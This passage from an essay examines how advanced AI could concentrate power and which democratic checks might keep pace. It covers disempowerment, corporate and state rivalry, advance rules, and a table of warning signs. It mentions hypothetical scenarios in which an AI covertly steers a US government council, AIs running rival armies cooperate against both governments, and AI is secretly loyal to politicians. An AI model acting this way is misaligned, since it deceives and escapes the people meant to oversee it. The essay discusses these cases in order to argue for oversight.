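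Hadshar describes a mixed case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, elections continue, and voters grow richer and support whichever candidate offers them the most, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Whether gradual change ends this way depends on whether the owners of AI can still control it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone could closely oversee so much work done so fast.

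*Gradual Disempowerment* has two weaknesses. First, American unemployment was still below 5 per cent in 2026, so the replacement of workers that the rest of its scenario depends on has barely begun. Second, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, scenarios of this kind assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who are losing their jobs can still vote, and they might vote to interrupt that progress. The local votes against data centres show that opposition can form early.

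Governments funded by oil are a rough comparison, because they also depend less on taxpayers. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. Von Knebel (2026) also warns, in *Tearing at the Seams?*, that modern democracy grew out of an unusual set of conditions that may not last.

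### Whether companies and states restrain one another

If several companies have equally good AI, a government does not have to depend on any one of them. But Cotra notes that it is hard to keep companies equally matched, and that a tighter race leaves them less room to make their AI safe.

Competition also makes it harder for a company to refuse a government. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI agreed to a contract within about a day. A company with no close rival could have refused more effectively, but the government would also have found it harder to control.

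The history of private business under autocrats is not encouraging either. A writer with a book on the subject told Fortune that dictatorships are as repressive as ever. Forty years ago, many people expected privatisation and open markets to push dictatorships towards democracy by making citizens less dependent on the state.

Rival states can deter each other from conquest, but they cannot easily stop a foreign leader from seizing power in their own country. Their rivalry may even help that leader. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, fear of China leads the US government to merge its AI projects under a secret council of officials and executives, and one company's AI gradually comes to steer the council's decisions. Cotra suggests that unreliable AI systems running the American and Chinese armies might cooperate against both governments.

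### Checks that could work at higher speed

A check does not have to be fast if people set it up in advance. If a law already requires companies to wait before using a new model for research, it applies the day they finish training the model. An inspector who already has the authority to stop a training run does not need to wait for Congress to vote.

Cotra suggests two such rules, and outsiders would need to verify that companies follow both. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody could keep the best AI private. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and make it hard for the chief executive to secretly change that.

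The rule on sales conflicts with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public to give software maintainers a head start. A narrower version could require companies to share such models with selected outsiders. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she would like several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems, and she favours AI tools that help people make sense of events. With such access and tools, a court or a congressional committee could examine a company's evidence in days, though its members would still have to reach agreement at human speed.

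Citizens could also use AI to test politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own earlier statements, as Page (2026) imagines in *AI and democracy*. This works only if the AI is not secretly loyal to those politicians, so independent audits of the models matter as much as access to them.

Armies and agencies could also keep people in the posts where a refusal matters most, even when AI is cheaper. Competition would push them to use AI instead, and 80,000 Hours warns that leaders may remove safeguards they find inconvenient. These posts would be easier to protect before a leader has AI that can fill them.

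### Signs that the balance is moving

Several developments would indicate that these checks are weakening:

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | About 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic | Further acceleration while officials take as long as before |
| Lead of the top company | A few months at most | A lead that grows with each new model |
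| Outsiders' access | Evaluators saw a lot but could publish little | Companies admit fewer evaluators or show them less |
| Government power over companies | Officials can get a model withdrawn | Officials back down because they need the company's AI |
| People who can refuse orders | Armies and agencies still need many | AI takes over posts that control weapons or arrests |
| Labour's share of the US economy | Around 60 per cent for over a century | A lasting fall as companies automate |

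Some of these signs could mislead. Labour's share of income could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions. A company might also keep a powerful model private out of caution, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Secrecy is more worrying if neither officials nor outside evaluators can use the model, because nobody outside the company knows what it can do.
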